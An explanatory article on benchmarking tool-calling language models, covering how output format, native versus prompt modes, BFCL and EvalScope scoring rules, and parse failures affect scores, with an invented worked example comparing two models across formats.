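The range between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across formats is hard to interpret, because chance alone makes it positive even when format has no effect. If a model's true accuracy is 50% in all five formats and chance errors are independent, then with 1,000 items per format the standard error is 1.6 points and the expected range is 2.33 times as large, or 3.7 points. With 100 items per format, the expected range is almost 12 points. Using the same items in every format makes the errors less independent, which usually reduces the range. The study reports confidence intervals to account for this chance variation.

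The range also depends on which formats the designers include. Adding a rare notation such as TOON would widen it for most models, even if no developer planned to use that notation.

### What each policy makes comparable

| Policy | Fair comparison | Misleading comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One strict format | Models in software that uses exactly that format | Tool choice, if some models know the format better |
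| Native function calling | Models as providers offer them | Models given identical prompts |
| Lenient parsing or scoring by meaning | Choice of tools and arguments | How often the calls would run in strict software |
| Separate format score | Formatting and tool choice, side by side | Tool choice, if the valid replies cover different items |
| Several formats | How stable each model's score is | Ranges from tests with different formats |

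Researchers can also test models in both a shared format and each model's native format. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), a comparison of training methods, uses one JSON syntax in both its training examples and its own tests, so training could raise scores on those tests simply by teaching the syntax. The study also runs BFCL and API-Bank in each model's native format and reports those results separately. If a training method raises scores in both settings, practice with one syntax is a less likely explanation for the gains.

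### BFCL's modes and its format-sensitivity test

BFCL offers both native function calling and prompt mode. In its software, model names for native runs end in "-FC", as in `gpt-4o-2024-11-20-FC`. One model can therefore have two entries, and the difference between their scores estimates how much the interface affects that model's performance. Comparing one model's native entry with another model's prompt entry mixes the effect of the interface with the difference between the models.

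Reporting only the score from the better mode, as the EngGPT2 study did, shows what a developer could achieve by trying both. But it slightly favors models that support both modes, because their reported score is the higher of two. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in both modes, the better of two independent runs of 300 items will average about 81.3%.

Developers must write a handler for each model they add, according to the package's documentation, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. A handler is the code that connects a model to the test and reads the model's replies. BFCL then compares the structure of each extracted call with the reference, but a faulty handler can still lower its model's score.

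EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a version of the test for that evaluation framework, converts underscores in function names to dots by default, probably because some native interfaces don't allow dots in names. Without such a rule, the scorer could reject a correct native call to `AirbnbSearch_search_property_by_place`.

EvalScope's version has 5,106 items in 22 categories. They include 800 longer conversations, 465 memory tasks and 200 web searches. Another 1,124 items, or 22%, are requests that none of the listed tools can answer, so the correct response is to make no call. In one, the user asks for the area of a triangle, but the only tool calculates body mass index.

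BFCL counts an unreadable call as no call, so a model that can't write readable calls does very well on items without a suitable tool. In the 2025 reruns by Chen, Song and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B scored 100 on these items and 0 in every category that requires a call. Qwen2-1.5B averaged 55.3 in the basic call categories but scored only 8.3 on the basic items without a suitable tool. So a score of 100 on such items is evidence of good judgment only if the model can also write readable calls when it needs them.

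An incomplete run can also distort the totals. If a user leaves out a category, BFCL's summary scores count it as zero. A model that scores 80% on every category in the run would get 60% overall if the missing categories carried a quarter of the weight. Another option calculates accuracy only over the items with stored replies. If some replies are missing because requests failed, the result is closer to conditional accuracy than to a strict score.

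BFCL's version 4 added tests of web search, memory and format sensitivity. The overview in EvalScope also mentions format sensitivity, but none of EvalScope's 22 categories tests it. A total reported as a "BFCL v4" score may therefore not measure how a change of format affects the model's performance.

A test that varies the output notation has to run in prompt mode, and its designers may have to change the scorer too. Kutschka and Geiger report that BFCL's program for longer conversations is written for Python-style calls. A model's sensitivity to notation in prompt mode doesn't show how reliable its native calls are.

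### Is valid JSON part of the skill?

Ye and colleagues call format alignment a fundamental capability for using tools. Software can't run a call it can't parse, and the user is left with a failed booking whether the model chose the wrong hotel or left out a brace. Native interfaces don't fully solve the problem, since some hosts of Kimi K2 returned many calls that didn't fit the tool's schema.

Chen, Chen and Kong agree that following a format is useful in deployed software, but they object when researchers treat it as evidence of better problem-solving. Their experiments tested "skills", which are written instructions extracted from another model's successful answers and added to the prompt. One skill raised Qwen3-8B's strict BFCL score by 11.3 points, while a short instruction that only described the expected format raised it by 21.3. For Llama-3.1-70B, the skill added 1.0 point and the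 format instruction added 65.0. The format instruction contained no procedure for choosing tools, so a better procedure can't explain its larger gains.

These results also weaken the claim that a strict score predicts performance in deployment. A developer who saw Llama-3.1-70B fail this way would add the missing instruction, so the low score would come from a setup that nobody would use. Real software may also send an error message and let the model try again, which often fixes a malformed call. But adding a format instruction doesn't always help, since the same kind of prompt lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 8 points.

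If a score is meant to predict performance in deployment, format errors should count, but the test should use the planned product's prompt, parser, host and retry rules. A public leaderboard is a good guide only to the extent that its setup resembles the product's.

If a score is meant to measure planning or tool choice, designers should remove as many format errors as they can. Two ways of doing this gave similar scores for Qwen3-14B. Its strict score with the basic prompt was 64.3. Accepting other key names would have raised it to at least 77.6, by the same reasoning as for the 4B model. With an instruction that stated the format, its strict score was 79.3. Most of the gain from the instruction therefore probably came from using the right keys, not from choosing better tools.

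### An example of reporting two formats

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models each answer the same 400 requests, once in JSON and once in the line format. A parse failure counts as a wrong answer.

| Model and format | Parsed | Correct | Parse rate | Conditional accuracy | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, JSON | 392 | 310 | 98.0% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Model A, lines | 396 | 312 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
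| Model B, JSON | 300 | 255 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 63.8% |
| Model B, lines | 392 | 328 | 98.0% | 83.7% | 82.0% |

Model A leads by almost 14 points in JSON, and model B leads by four points in lines. Because every row covers the same requests, McNemar's test can compare any two of them:

| Comparison | Right only in the first | Right only in the second | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, both in JSON | 95 | 40 | Below 0.001 |
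| A and B, both in lines | 36 | 52 | 0.11 |
| A in JSON and A in lines | 14 | 16 | 0.86 |
| B in JSON and B in lines | 9 | 82 | Below 0.001 |

The format effect is −0.5 points for A and −18.3 for B. B's JSON reply didn't parse on 100 requests, 76 of which it answered correctly in lines. On the other 300 requests, it was right 255 times in JSON and 252 times in lines. Almost all of B's loss in JSON therefore comes from replies that didn't parse.

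The results support some claims about the models better than others:

- **"A is better at using tools."** This doesn't survive the change of format, because A leads only in JSON.
- **"A is the better choice for software that accepts only this JSON format and allows no retries."** The results support this, but the claim is limited to that setup.
- **"B chooses tools better than A."** The results don't establish this. B has higher conditional accuracy in both formats, but its JSON figure leaves out a quarter of the requests, and its lead in lines could be due to chance.
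- **"B's low JSON score shows that it chooses tools badly."** The line format contradicts this, because B answered 82% of the same requests correctly.

How a benchmark combines scores from the two formats can change which model ranks first. Model A leads 77.8% to 72.9% when the formats are averaged, but model B leads 82.0% to 78.0% when each model is scored on its better format. Publishing all four rows and the paired counts lets readers choose the comparison that fits their purpose.

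Such reversals also happen with real models. In the tests by Patel and colleagues, GPT-4o beat GPT-5 by about 10 points with native JSON calls but trailed it by 21 points when the models wrote code. The models' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either format, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But because of the line-break errors in GPT-4o's scripts, the results don't show which model is better at choosing tools.
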